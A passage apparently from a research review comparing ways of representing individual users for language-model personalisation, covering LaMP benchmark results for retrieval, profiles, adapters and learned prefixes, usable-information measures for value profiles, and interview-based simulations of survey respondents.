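| Year | 2024 | 2024 | 2026 |
| Base model | Flan-T5-XXL (11 billion parameters) | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Task training on other people's data | No | Yes | Yes |
| Test users | A different user for each question | The 100 with the longest histories | The same split, with 49 to 101 users per task |
| Test questions per task | 1,250 to 2,500 | 107 to 6,275 | 107 to 6,275 |
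| Average history, by task | 16 to 205 items | 56 to 960 items | 56 to 960 items |
| Result | Retrieval +14.92%, adapters +1.07%, both +15.98% | A combination with an adapter is best on all seven tasks | Prefixes are best or tied on all 12 measures |

In each study, the best-performing method was one that the study's researchers had helped develop. This includes the selection model behind Salemi and Zamani's best retrieval results. The results may still be right, but researchers tend to tune their own method more carefully than the methods they compare it with.

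### Why the two 2024 studies disagree

Salemi and Zamani's percentages are average improvements over the same model without personalisation. The gains from retrieval varied widely between tasks. Accuracy on citations rose by 34 per cent and ROUGE-1 on email subjects by 29 per cent, but ROUGE-1 on scholarly titles rose by less than 1 per cent. The comparison favours retrieval somewhat, because the selection model was trained on other people's data, while each adapter was trained on only one person's. But plain BM25, which needs no training, improved the main metrics by about 9 per cent on average, compared with about 1 per cent for the adapters.

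The adapters probably did poorly partly because Flan-T5-XXL had not been trained on other people's examples of these tasks. Without history, its accuracy on citations was 0.502, about chance for a choice between two papers. The adapters were trained to write abstracts from titles instead of choosing citations, and accuracy never rose above 0.506. Tan, Zeng and colleagues first trained Llama-2-7B on 7,919 citation questions from other researchers. This raised its starting accuracy to 0.659, so a personal adapter could adjust a model that already did the task better than chance.

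Tan, Zeng and colleagues also chose people with more data. Their test users averaged 443 papers for the title task and 960 reviews for the rating task, compared with 88 and 185 in Salemi and Zamani's study. But history length doesn't explain the film-tag results well. Tan, Zeng and colleagues' users averaged only 56 past films on that task, partly because each user also supplied about 33 test questions, while Salemi and Zamani's averaged 87. Yet adapters raised accuracy from 0.478 to 0.600 in Tan, Zeng and colleagues' study, and only from 0.359 to 0.360 in Salemi and Zamani's. The number of films per user in Salemi and Zamani's study is heavily skewed, so many of their users probably had far fewer than 87, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

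The training settings differed too. Salemi and Zamani made 50 passes over each history, compared with three for Tan, Zeng and colleagues, and used a learning rate 50 times higher. Surprisingly, that much training had almost no effect on film tags. No study has varied task training, history length and training settings one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

The two studies also disagree less than their headline results suggest. The table shows Tan, Zeng and colleagues' results on the main metric for each task.

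| Task (metric) | No personalisation | Four retrieved items | Profile | Adapter | Adapter and four items | Adapter, profile and one item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation (accuracy) | 0.659 | 0.691 | 0.756 | 0.683 | 0.723 | 0.797 |
| News category (accuracy) | 0.787 | 0.832 | 0.817 | 0.810 | 0.838 | 0.831 |
| Film tag (accuracy) | 0.478 | 0.622 | 0.534 | 0.600 | 0.645 | 0.648 |
| Product rating (MAE, lower is better) | 0.223 | 0.232 | 0.321 | 0.179 | 0.223 | 0.143 |
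| News headline (ROUGE-1) | 0.186 | 0.198 | 0.187 | 0.191 | 0.199 | 0.194 |
| Scholarly title (ROUGE-1) | 0.476 | 0.499 | 0.486 | 0.519 | 0.526 | 0.525 |
| Tweet (ROUGE-1) | 0.527 | 0.562 | 0.542 | 0.539 | 0.581 | 0.577 |

Four retrieved items beat the adapter alone on five of the seven tasks, and the adapter did better on ratings and titles. With only one retrieved item, the adapter won on four tasks, lost on two and tied on headlines. Tan, Zeng and colleagues' claim that their method beats every prompt-based baseline therefore depends on combining the adapter with retrieval. Both studies are consistent with retrieval usually being the better choice if a system can use only one of the two, though they disagree about how much an adapter helps.

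### TAP-PER's lead

*Beyond Retrieval* uses the same data split as Tan, Zeng and colleagues, but leaves out the tweets and uses a newer base model. The Profile-to-PEFT column shows results for the hypernetwork that generates an adapter from a text profile.

| Task (metric) | Task training only | Four retrieved items | Profile | Adapter | Adapter and one item | Profile-to-PEFT | TAP-PER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
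| Citation (accuracy) | 0.642 | 0.659 | 0.683 | 0.654 | 0.675 | 0.724 | 0.732 |
| News category (accuracy) | 0.789 | 0.803 | 0.787 | 0.794 | 0.809 | 0.803 | 0.838 |
| Film tag (accuracy) | 0.595 | 0.598 | 0.592 | 0.679 | 0.542 | 0.645 | 0.751 |
| Product rating (MAE, lower is better) | 0.286 | 0.393 | 0.304 | 0.218 | 0.223 | 0.201 | 0.170 |
| News headline (ROUGE-1) | 0.202 | 0.201 | 0.193 | 0.202 | 0.207 | 0.209 | 0.219 |
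| Scholarly title (ROUGE-1) | 0.512 | 0.516 | 0.491 | 0.502 | 0.510 | 0.495 | 0.538 |

With Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, TAP-PER was best on 10 of the 12 measures. It lost on both measures for scholarly titles, where its ROUGE-1 score was 0.495, compared with 0.512 for two retrieved items. The size of an advantage on one task depends heavily on the base model. With the change to Qwen3-4B, TAP-PER's lead over Profile-to-PEFT shrank from 10.6 points to 0.7 on film tags and grew from 0.8 points to 12.3 on citations.

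### How many answers separate the methods?

The citation test has only 123 questions. If p is the share of correct answers and n the number of questions, the standard error of an accuracy score is

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.659 × 0.341 / 123) ≈ 0.043

A score of 0.659 could easily be 0.04 higher or lower with a different sample of questions. OPPU's gain, from 0.659 to 0.683, is smaller than that and comes from three more correct answers. TAP-PER's lead over Profile-to-PEFT, 0.732 to 0.724, comes from one more correct answer.

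Comparing two systems on the same questions is more precise than these standard errors suggest, because questions that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference. If the adapter corrected ten answers and spoiled seven, the standard error of the difference would be about √17, or four answers, which is still more than the three it gained. Even in the adapter's best case, where it corrected three answers and spoiled none, all three changes would go in the same direction a quarter of the time if each were equally likely to go either way. Tan, Zeng and colleagues mark this gain as statistically significant, but a test on these 123 answers could not support that.

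Some of the differences on citations are much larger. The model with an adapter, a profile and one retrieved item answered 98 questions correctly, compared with 81 for the non-personalised model, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance. The profile alone got 93 right, so most of the gain may not have needed an adapter.

The rating test has 112 reviews. TAP-PER's total error was 19 stars, compared with 21 for its closest competitor, a version of Per-Pcs that also uses retrieved items and a profile. OPPU's adapter reduced the total from 25 to 20. Different predictions on a few reviews could reverse the order of several methods.

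Film tags are a much better test. With 3,302 questions, the standard error for TAP-PER's score of 0.751 is 0.0075, and its 7.2-point lead over the adapter amounts to about 238 answers. However, the questions come from only 100 people, and answers for the same person tend to be right or wrong together. If the correlation between two answers for one person is 0.1, the variance grows by a factor of about

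1 + (33 − 1) × 0.1 = 4.2

The standard error then doubles to 0.015. TAP-PER's lead would still be about three standard errors of the difference, even without the added precision of comparing both methods on the same questions. The news-category test has more questions, 6,033, but they come from 49 journalists. The same correlation would give a standard error of 0.017, so TAP-PER's 2.1-point lead over the next-best method is less secure than it would be with 6,033 independent questions.

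Retraining the same design can also change its score. In a separate set of runs in *Beyond Retrieval*, TAP-PER scored 0.744 rather than 0.751 on film tags, and 0.529 rather than 0.538 on titles. Differences of less than a point (0.01) are therefore weak evidence, even on the larger tests.

### Baselines that move between papers

Profile prompting scored 0.756 on citations in Tan, Zeng and colleagues' study and 0.683 in *Beyond Retrieval*, a difference of nine answers on the same 123 questions. Both studies used Vicuna-7B to write the profiles. The higher score would have exceeded TAP-PER's 0.732.

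The baselines also differ. Llama-3.1-8B with task training and no information about the user got 59.5 per cent of film tags right, while Llama-2-7B needed a personal adapter to reach 60.0 per cent. Changing the base model and training procedure therefore improved accuracy about as much as adding the adapter.

Retrieval results differed most between the two papers. Adding four retrieved items raised film-tag accuracy by 14.4 points in Tan, Zeng and colleagues' study, but by 0.3 points in *Beyond Retrieval*, where it also made rating predictions clearly worse. The reason may be that Tan, Zeng and colleagues trained a separate base model with retrieved items in its prompts. *Beyond Retrieval* describes its retrieval and profile baselines as changing no model parameters, so its model may not have been trained to use such items. If so, its results underestimate how much retrieval can help a model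 that has been.

TAP-PER's lead looks smaller beside other published results. The best 2024 combination used an older base model, yet it got eight more citation questions right than TAP-PER, had a lower rating error (0.143 against 0.170) and tied on news categories. *Beyond Retrieval* reports a film-tag accuracy of 0.694 for its own implementation of *PROPER*, the method with population, group and personal adapters. *PROPER* itself reported 0.747 with Llama-2-7B, almost the same as TAP-PER's 0.751, though the test questions may have differed.

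### Do combinations help?

Tan, Zeng and colleagues found that adding an adapter to retrieval improved scores by an average of 2.48 per cent across tasks. This is closer to the roughly one-point gain that Salemi and Zamani found from the same combination. On film tags, the gain shrank from 3.9 points with one retrieved item in the prompt to 2.3 with four. The adapter and the retrieved history probably supply some of the same information, so the adapter adds less when the prompt contains more history.

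A profile and retrieved items seem to complement each other better for predicting ratings. In the 2024 study, the profile alone raised the error from 0.223 to 0.321, and adding one past review brought it back to 0.223. BLUE's profiles showed the same pattern.

A combination can also do worse than one of its parts. In *Beyond Retrieval*, adding one retrieved item to an OPPU adapter lowered film-tag accuracy from 0.679 to 0.542, below that of the model with no personalisation. That is about 450 fewer correct answers, far too many to be sampling error. The combination doesn't always reduce accuracy, since adding a retrieved item raised it from 0.600 to 0.626 in the original OPPU study and from 0.427 to 0.468 in *Beyond Retrieval*'s tests with Qwen3-4B. The adapter may have learned from prompts without retrieved items and then handled the longer prompts badly, but *Beyond Retrieval* doesn't test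 this explanation. A combination of formats therefore needs its own test, even if each part works well alone.

### The effect of history length

Salemi and Zamani checked whether adapters helped people more when their histories were longer. They gave each person a value of 1 if personalisation improved the score and −1 if it worsened it, and left out the many people whose scores didn't change. For adapters, this value rose with history length on five of the seven tasks. For retrieval, it fell with history length across all users, which they attribute to the right items being harder to find in a longer history.

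Scholarly titles were an exception for adapters. Salemi and Zamani examined 18 cases in which an adapter had lowered the score, and in 17 of them the person was not the main author of most papers in the history. People with long publication lists may be senior researchers whose co-authors did much of the writing, in which case a longer history doesn't necessarily provide more data about that person.

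Salemi and Zamani conclude in the published version of their study that retrieval suits cold-start users and that adapters perform better with more data. But their analysis records only whether a score rose or fell, so it can't show how long a user's history must be before an adapter beats retrieval, or whether one ever does.

Tan, Zeng and colleagues tested models on film tags and tweets for people at several levels of activity. Models with adapters did better than the baselines at every level, and the advantage of combining an adapter with retrieval grew with history length. Each level had only 20 people, so the pattern is more informative than the size of any one difference. Park and colleagues found that training an OPPU adapter on only ten examples gave almost no improvement.

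A history encoder may need less data from each new person because it has already learned from other people. *Beyond Retrieval* tested TAP-PER on people outside its personalised training, giving them no stored prefix and limiting how many of their past items the model received. Film-tag accuracy stayed between 0.626 and 0.629 whatever the limit, possibly because the encoder learns little about a person's tagging habits without a stored prefix. On titles, ROUGE-L rose from 0.504 with the shortest histories to 0.540 with longer ones.

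### Replications and newer models

The finding that retrieval helps has the broadest support. *ClusterRAG* (2026) used a retrieval method that also draws on similar users, and improved both Flan-T5-XXL and Qwen2-7B-Instruct on citations, tags and titles without further training. *Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users* (2026) tested a frozen model on 200 people and reports 95 per cent confidence intervals, which are rare in this literature:

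| What the model received | LaMP-2 accuracy | Rating error (MAE, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.645 (0.576 to 0.711) | 0.500 (0.420 to 0.585) |
| Random-user control | 0.665 (0.597 to 0.730) | 0.565 (0.475 to 0.660) |
| Text profile | 0.745 (0.685 to 0.805) | 0.450 (0.370 to 0.535) |
| Five retrieved items | 0.765 (0.705 to 0.820) | 0.285 (0.220 to 0.355) |
| Twenty retrieved items | 0.790 (0.735 to 0.845) | 0.250 (0.190 to 0.315) |

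On LaMP-2, the tag or category task, the intervals for profiles and retrieval overlapped widely. On ratings, retrieval was clearly better than the profile. The random-user control did no better than no information about the user, which suggests that the retrieved reviews helped because they came from the right person.

Evidence for the trained formats comes mostly from the developers of competing methods. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* reran retrieval, OPPU, Per-Pcs and Profile-to-PEFT using OPPU's test procedure. Its own method, LINEUP, had the best results on all 12 measures, averaged over three runs. LINEUP trains only eight numbers for each person, compared with 4.19 million for a private adapter. It also uses the person's history to choose from a shared bank of adapter components, so the eight numbers are not the whole user model. The paper did not compare LINEUP with TAP-PER,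 so it is unclear which of these two 2026 methods is better.

The paper also suggests why so few numbers per user might be enough. Thirty-two directions learned from some users' adapters accounted for 54 to 68 per cent of other users' adapter changes, measured by squared size, compared with less than 1 per cent for random directions. This is consistent with the similarities that Tan, Zeng and colleagues found between personal adapters.

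Adapters did much better than retrieval in one test outside LaMP. *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (2026) measured the probability each model assigned to text in the style of 50 fictional personas. The adapter assigned a higher probability than retrieval on 240 of 250 records, while retrieval was indistinguishable from no history. The average difference was about 0.41 in log-probability per token, which makes each token roughly 1.5 times as probable. Adapter training directly raises the probability of a person's text, so this measure favors adapters more than a comparison of finished outputs would. The result still suggests that LaMP's short answers may not show everything adapters learn about style.

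None of these LaMP comparisons uses a frontier model of 2026. The newest base model is Qwen3.5-9B, which Liu and colleagues kept frozen while comparing ways to select retrieved history. One obstacle is the amount of computation required, as Salemi and Zamani used more than 10,000 hours of processor time on a single base model. Another is that researchers can't attach their own prefixes or adapters to a model whose weights are private. Hayashi and Shin tested GPT-5.6-terra and Claude Opus 5.5, but they used a different benchmark and compared only amounts of history in the prompt.

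In *Reflective Personalization Optimization*, Hao, Tan and colleagues (2025) avoid the access problem by training a smaller model to rewrite a closed model's generic answers using items from the user's history. They report better results on LaMP than with retrieval or adapters. As with Persona-Plug, some of the improvement may come from learning the tasks, because the rewriting model is trained on LaMP's correct answers and rewarded on LaMP's metrics.

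The table gives a rough assessment of each format on LaMP.

| Format | Data needed from the person | Best tasks | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved history | A few relevant items | Citations and email subjects; ratings with a frozen model | Strongest, with gains across several papers and models, but smaller or absent in some tests with task-trained models |
| Text profile | Enough items to summarise | Citations | Moderate for citations, though scores vary between papers; poor for ratings |
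| Learned prefix (TAP-PER) | Some history for the shared encoder; more to train a stored prefix | Film tags | Good on film tags with Llama-3.1-8B, but no independent replication |
| Per-user adapter | Usually dozens to hundreds of items | Film tags, ratings and scholarly titles | Mixed, since gains range from almost none to 12 points on film tags; rating and title tests are small |
| Adapter with retrieved history or a profile | As for an adapter | All seven tasks in the OPPU study | Mixed, because adding retrieval lowered film-tag accuracy by 14 points in one later test |
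| Latent-variable reward model | Choices between answers, which LaMP's histories lack | Not tested | None from LaMP |

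## How can we measure what a user model loses about a person?

LaMP scores depend on the format of the user model, the base model, the task training and the metric. To isolate what a format loses, a researcher has to keep the decoder and the questions fixed and change only what the decoder receives about the person. Sorensen and colleagues designed such a comparison for value profiles, which are text descriptions of the values behind a person's ratings.

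### Usable information

The method trains two copies of the same decoder. One copy receives a user model with every question, and the other receives nothing about the person. Both then predict the answers of people who were absent from the training data. The usable information in the user model is the difference between their average log-losses:

usable information = loss with nothing − loss with the user model

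Suppose the decoder's loss is 1.00 with no information about the person, 0.80 with all of their past ratings as examples, and 0.85 with a text profile based on the same ratings. The examples reduce the loss by 0.20 and the profile reduces it by 0.15, so the profile keeps 0.15 / 0.20, or 75 per cent, of the usable information the examples provide. At these losses, the decoder typically assigns the person's actual answer a probability of 0.37 with no information, 0.45 with the examples and 0.43 with the profile.

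The profile provides 75 per cent of what this decoder can get from the examples, which may be much less than there is to know about the person. If a close friend could reach a loss of 0.50, the examples would give the decoder 40 per cent of the friend's advantage, and the profile would give it 30 per cent.

The decoder without user information also trains on the task, so it already predicts how people in general answer. This avoids a problem in some LaMP comparisons, where a trained method was compared with an untrained one. But the result applies only to the questions in the test. BLUE's profiles, for example, were much better at predicting purchases than at predicting star ratings.

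An average can also hide people whom the user model makes harder to predict. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that usable information can be negative for a single case. If a profile lowers the probability of someone's actual answer from 0.4 to 0.3, the usable information for that answer is ln 0.3 − ln 0.4, or about −0.29.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) introduced usable information in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* because Shannon's information theory does not account for the computation needed to extract information. An opponent's encrypted messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, even if nobody who intercepts them can break the code. Usable information equals ordinary mutual information when there are no limits on the decoder.

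In that unlimited case, Tishby and colleagues' point about lossy compression applies, and a summary can't hold more information than its source. If m is the summary, H the history and Y the person's answers, then

I(H; Y) = I(m; Y) + I(H; Y | m)

The last term is what the history still adds for someone who has already read the summary, and it can't be negative.

A limited decoder may still do better with the summary. One that counts badly, for example, could learn more from a sentence saying how often the film reviewer gives five stars than from her 200 reviews. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes this point about processed data in general. If the profile in the example had a loss of 0.78, it would "keep" 110 per cent of the usable information, because it made the ratings easier to use.

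### How much value profiles keep

Sorensen and colleagues tested value profiles on six datasets of multiple-choice judgements. The last column is the mean number of ratings per rater.

| Dataset | What the raters judged | Options | Raters | Ratings | Ratings per rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | US opinion-poll questions | 2 to 6 | 10,000 | 731,000 | 73 |
| Hatespeech-Kumar | Whether a text is hate speech | 2 | 864 | 37,000 | 43 |
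| DICES | Toxicity of a text | 3 | 160 | 65,000 | 406 |
| ValuePrism | Whether an act is moral | 3 | 4,500 | 199,000 | 44 |
| Habermas-Likert | UK political opinions | 7 | 259 | 3,100 | 12 |
| PRISM | Which chatbot answer is better | 2 | 1,400 | 8,000 | 6 |

The researchers split each rater's answers at random, gave one part to the encoder, and had the decoder predict the rest. They trained the decoder, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, on half of the raters and tested it on the other half, repeating this with five different splits. They compared four inputs: no information about the rater, all the available demographic facts, a value profile, and the raw ratings as examples.

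The examples held the most usable information, followed by the profiles and then the demographic facts. On OpinionQA, however, demographics beat the profiles because political affiliation predicts answers to political questions so well. On the other datasets, demographics generally gave a small, statistically insignificant improvement. Profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro kept more than 70 per cent of the examples' usable information on each of the four large datasets. The results for Habermas-Likert and PRISM are too noisy for a firm comparison.

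The 70 per cent also depends on which model writes the profile. Profiles written by two Gemma 2 models helped on three of the large datasets but gave no significant improvement on DICES. Gemini is stronger than the decoder, so it may have done some of the reasoning that the decoder would otherwise have to do from the raw ratings. All these models date from 2024, and a stronger decoder might gain more from the examples, which would reduce the profile's share.

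Sorensen and colleagues treated each value, right or duty in the ValuePrism dataset as a separate rater. These raters are not people, and a short description of values should suit them unusually well, so the evidence about people comes from the other three large datasets.

The decoder seems to respond to what the profiles mean. Sorensen and colleagues gave Gemini a question, two profiles and the decoder's two predictions, and asked which prediction went with which profile. One question was whether it is moral to refuse a vaccine, where one profile put the collective good first and the other stressed individual liberty. Gemini matched them correctly in 80 to 96 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset. However, the test used the profiles whose predictions differed most, so it shows little about small differences between profiles.

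### Eight profiles for everybody

Sorensen and colleagues then replaced the individual profiles with a few shared ones. They took 100 profiles at random and had the decoder predict raters' known ratings from each one. A search procedure picked the two, four or eight profiles that worked best when each rater was given the one that best predicted their known ratings. They assigned profiles to new raters in the same way.

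On OpinionQA and DICES, eight shared profiles did about as well as individual ones. Two shared profiles kept 51 per cent of the usable information on OpinionQA and 60 per cent on DICES. Recording which of eight profiles a person has takes three bits, so the extra detail in individual profiles apparently helped the decoder little on these questions.

One explanation is that people's answers to these questions differ in only a few ways, so the individual profiles may be accurate but contain details that don't matter for them. One of the OpinionQA groups consisted almost entirely of conservatives and another mostly of liberals. The two DICES profiles described people with high and low tolerance for offensive language.

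Alternatively, the individual profiles may describe people poorly. The system chose a shared profile for each person by checking its predictions against that person's ratings, but Gemini wrote the individual profiles without such a check. A well-chosen shared profile could therefore match an individual profile that contains mistakes. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give the decoder the profile of someone else in the same group. If its predictions stayed as good, the individual details weren't helping.

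On the hate-speech data and ValuePrism, shared profiles kept at least 20 per cent of the usable information but much less than individual profiles did, so individual detail matters for some questions. However, a profile that keeps 70 per cent of the usable information doesn't necessarily capture 70 per cent of what makes someone different from other people. On a political survey, much of that information may be which side the person is on.

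### The same choices for different reasons

Sorensen and colleagues warn that several different values could explain the same ratings, and that the encoder may pick one arbitrarily. Suppose Ruth and Daniel rate whether online comments are offensive. Nearly all the comments are by people mocking a friend's opinion, and both of them rate these as fine. Ruth reads them as banter between people who know each other. Daniel thinks opinions are fair game, whoever is talking, but that nobody should mock what a person is. They disagree only when the situation changes:

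| Comment | Ruth | Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| A friend mocks a friend's opinion | Fine | Fine |
| A stranger mocks someone's opinion | Offensive | Fine |
| A friend mocks a friend's ethnicity | Fine | Offensive |

The profile "tolerates rough language" would predict nearly all of Ruth's and Daniel's past ratings. A profile that gave Ruth's reason to Daniel would do the same for his, so the mistake would barely affect the measured loss. Suppose one test comment in 200 separates the two reasons, and on that comment the wrong profile gives Daniel's answer a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.9. The average loss rises by ln 9 / 200, or about 0.011 nats. If the profile had 0.15 nats of usable information with the right reason, it would still have about 0.14 with the wrong one.

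Accurate prediction is therefore weak evidence that a user model captures how someone interprets a situation. On some tasks, a model may be able to predict accurately without interpreting the situation at all. When Wu and colleagues mismatched users' past inputs and outputs, scores on headline generation hardly changed.

### Tests that could tell Ruth from Daniel

Most studies hold out a random part of each person's answers, so the test has the same mix of situations as the history. A harder test would hold out a whole kind of situation. For example, the system could learn from ratings of comments between friends and then predict ratings of comments between strangers. But if Ruth's history contains nothing about strangers, even a perfect reader couldn't know what she would answer. A good user model should then give both answers substantial probability, so the test should score probabilities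 instead of single guesses.

Researchers could also change only one detail, showing Ruth the same comment once from a friend and once from a stranger, and score whether the system predicts the change in her rating. A system that has learned only that she is lenient would predict no change. Researchers would have to vary the order between people and leave some time between the two versions, since Ruth might otherwise try to be consistent.

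A more direct method is to ask people about their reasons. Ruth could read the reason in her profile next to the one in Daniel's, without knowing which was hers, and pick the one that describes her better. People can be wrong about why they do things, so we should also check whether the reason she picks predicts her new choices. Sorensen and colleagues suggest future work on how well people feel their profiles represent them.

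A person's consistency limits what any of these tests can show. If Ruth rates the same comment differently two weeks later, a wrong prediction may reflect her uncertainty rather than a fault in the user model. Researchers can estimate how consistent people are by asking everyone the same questions twice.

### Interviews and their summaries

The best evidence on what different formats keep from the same material comes from an interview study, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI voice interviewer spent about two hours with each of 1,052 US adults, asking about their life stories, families, work, health and politics. The transcripts averaged 6,491 words. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running US survey of people's attitudes and circumstances, took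 a personality test, played games for real money and participated in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

The first version of the study used GPT-4o. A 2026 revision repeated it with Claude Opus 5.5, which was 3.5 to 4.5 points more accurate on the GSS with every kind of input. The model read the information available about a participant and predicted their answers to 150 questions. Park and colleagues had removed 27 others that overlapped with the interview. Three of the researchers have since co-founded a company that develops such simulations.

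| Information about the participant | Predictor | GSS answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| None (always the most common answer) | – | 59.3% |
| Age, gender, race, ideology and party | Claude Opus 5.5 | 60.4% |
| Participant's own short self-description | Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.7% |
| Embedding of the interview | Trained classifier | 61.6% |
| Random fifth of the interview | Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% |
| Bullet-point summary of the interview | Claude Opus 5.5 | 68.7% |
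| Full interview | Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.4% |
| Answers to other survey questions | Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.3% |
| Interview and survey answers | Claude Opus 5.5 | 72.8% |
| Interview and survey answers | Qwen3.5-27B | 69.0% |
| Interview and survey answers | Qwen3.5-27B, fine-tuned | 75.2% |
| Participant's own answers two weeks later | – | 79.5% |

The summary kept 91 per cent of the full interview's lead over demographics, measured by correct answers. Value profiles kept 70 per cent, measured by log-loss. The summaries were also closer to their source, because GPT-4o listed the facts from the participant's main answers, whereas writing a value profile requires inferring a person's values from their ratings. The summary removed the participants' own wording, which would matter for imitating how they talk but hardly for predicting survey answers.

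The interviews also contained more than these questions needed, since a random fifth of the transcript kept 74 per cent of the lead. A summary may therefore be able to omit a lot before GSS accuracy falls. This result doesn't show how well a summary would work for questions about a single remark.

Text profiles that participants wrote themselves did no better than demographics. Each was only a brief paragraph about the person's background and personality, where people don't usually mention their views on public spending. A profile's content evidently matters more than whether it is in prose.

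The embedding result shows that one vector and one classifier worked badly together, so the comparison isn't a fair test of learned vectors. Park and colleagues averaged a general-purpose text embedding over the transcript and gave it to a classifier based on decision trees. Nobody had trained the vector to predict people's answers, and the classifier couldn't read the transcript as Opus could. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) explains that a representation can contain a lot of information in a form that a particular predictor can't use.

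Accuracy also depends on the decoder, even when the information stays the same. With identical interviews and survey answers, Qwen3.5-27B got 69.0 per cent right, Opus 72.8 per cent, and Qwen 75.2 per cent after training on other participants' answers. Fine-tuning Qwen with demographics alone gave 62.2 per cent, so the detailed information raised the trained model's accuracy by 13.0 points. It raised Opus's by a similar 12.4 points.

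### Facts, attitudes and actions

To see where the accuracy came from, Park and colleagues had Opus check the transcripts of 200 participants. Participants had stated the answers to 10.5 per cent of the GSS questions, and had stated or implied the answers to 41.4 per cent. For example, someone who mentions being on disability benefits for 17 years implies that they probably have no supervisor at work. The second figure is less certain because Opus was judging the kind of inference it makes itself.

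The transcript stated or implied 70 per cent of the answers to questions about facts and behaviour, compared with about 25 per cent for political and social attitudes. The interview also predicted facts 4.4 points better than survey answers did, while survey answers predicted attitudes better. Much of the interview's value therefore came from facts in the transcript or fairly simple conclusions drawn from them. Where the transcript neither stated nor clearly implied the answer, the interview still predicted it 5 points better than demographics did, which Park and colleagues can't fully explain.

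The money games come closer to a test in unfamiliar situations, because nobody had said in the interview how they would play. Participants decided, for instance, how much to give a stranger or contribute to a shared fund. The two-hour interview improved predictions of opinions but did very little to predict how people would act in the games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographics, 0.29 with the interview and survey answers, and 0.28 when predicting the average choice for everyone. Within each game, the correlation between predicted and actual choices averaged only 0.11 with the interview, compared with 0.44 between participants' first and second rounds.

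The experiments changed one detail of a situation, such as whether someone caused harm on purpose. When given interview and survey answers, the simulations predicted differences between the versions that were typically 4.9 times as large as the real ones, relative to the spread of answers. When given only demographics, they predicted differences 8.2 times as large. This was partly because simulated answers varied too little between people, but the predicted differences were also too large in absolute terms.

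Park and colleagues also compared how strongly groups such as men and women reacted. They found 12 differences between groups in the simulations, 11 of which were absent in the participants. But in four of the five experiments each person saw only one version, so the data from those experiments can't show whether the model predicted how any one person would react to the change.

The simulated people were also too consistent in their politics. The average correlation between their attitudes and their ideology was 0.38, compared with 0.26 for the participants. A user model like this can predict most of someone's views and still miss the ones that don't fit their ideology, such as a Republican's support for abortion rights.

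### Digital twins in new studies

Peng, Brucks and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested individual predictions on a wider range of questions. Each digital twin was a language model given one real person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. The researchers compared people's responses with those of their twins in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, including attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation.

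The average correlation between people and their twins was 0.20, so the twins accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation between people. They were only modestly more accurate than the same language model with no information about the person. The more than 500 answers used to build each twin therefore added little, although they gave it far more detail than most text profiles contain.

These results look much worse than those for the GSS. Park and colleagues report a correlation of 0.57 between interview-based predictions and participants' answers on ordered survey questions, though their method of calculating it tends to give higher values. The models also differ. Differences in the questions probably account for an important part of the gap, because the GSS asks about subjects close to those in the interviews and surveys, while Peng and colleagues used new studies on many subjects.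 The low correlations in the money games support this explanation.

Park and colleagues also repeated one of Peng and colleagues' checks, which compares each simulation with the answers the model gives when it knows nothing about the person. With demographics alone, the simulation matched these generic answers 75 per cent of the time and the participant's answers 61 per cent of the time. With the interview and survey answers, it matched the generic answers 64 per cent of the time and the participant's 73 per cent. The richer information made the simulation more like the individual, at least on the GSS. This check would be useful for any format, because a user model can be highly accurate just by predicting what most people answer.

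### How accurate could a prediction be?

The participants repeated 79.5 per cent of their GSS answers after two weeks. The best untrained simulation matched 72.8 per cent, which suggests it was 92 per cent as accurate as the participants themselves. Always giving the most common answer would score 75 per cent on this relative measure, so it is more informative to measure how much of the gap in accuracy between a simulation based on demographics and the participants' own retest is closed by adding other information. The interview alone closed 47 per cent of that gap, and the interview with survey answers closed 65 per cent.

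A system can predict a person's answers better than a retest does, although researchers often treat the retest as a ceiling. Suppose Ruth answers yes to a question with probability 0.9 each time, independently. Her two answers agree 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a system that always predicts yes is right 90 per cent of the time. The system does better because its prediction stays the same, while both of Ruth's answers can vary. In the original GPT-4o results, the simulations beat the retest on a few questions. For example, on whether participants' mothers had worked while they were growing up, the simulations matched participants' first answers about 5 per cent more often than the participants' own second answers did.

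The same applies to correlations. On ordered questions, participants' two sets of answers correlated at 0.76. If each answer is a stable opinion plus random variation, a perfect prediction of the stable opinion would correlate with one set of answers at √0.76, or 0.87. The simulation with interview and survey answers reached 0.64. Correcting for the random variation raises this to 0.74, on a scale where a perfect prediction would score 1. Simulations that score close to the retest correlation may therefore still miss much of what is stable about a person.

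Retest agreement can also be too high if people remember their first answers, or too low if they have really changed their minds. On 108 of 131 questions, Park and colleagues found higher correlations over two weeks than earlier estimates of GSS reliability from surveys two years apart, so real changes of mind probably had little effect, but memory may have raised the agreement.

Repeating the simulation shows that these user models also lose people's uncertainty. Given the same interview and survey answers again, Opus repeated 95 per cent of its own answers, while the participants in that check repeated 80 per cent of theirs. Counting correct answers doesn't penalise the extra consistency, but log-loss would if the model also assigned too much probability to its chosen answers.

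Consistency also varies between groups. With demographics alone, accuracy differed by 6.9 points between the best- and worst-predicted education groups. With interviews and survey answers, the gap was 2.7 points, and the participants' own consistency differed by 3.5 points. People who hadn't finished high school were among the hardest to predict, but their answers also changed most over the two weeks. A user model may score lower for such a group because its members' answers are less stable, even if it loses no more about them than about anyone else.

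## Can people read, check and correct each format?

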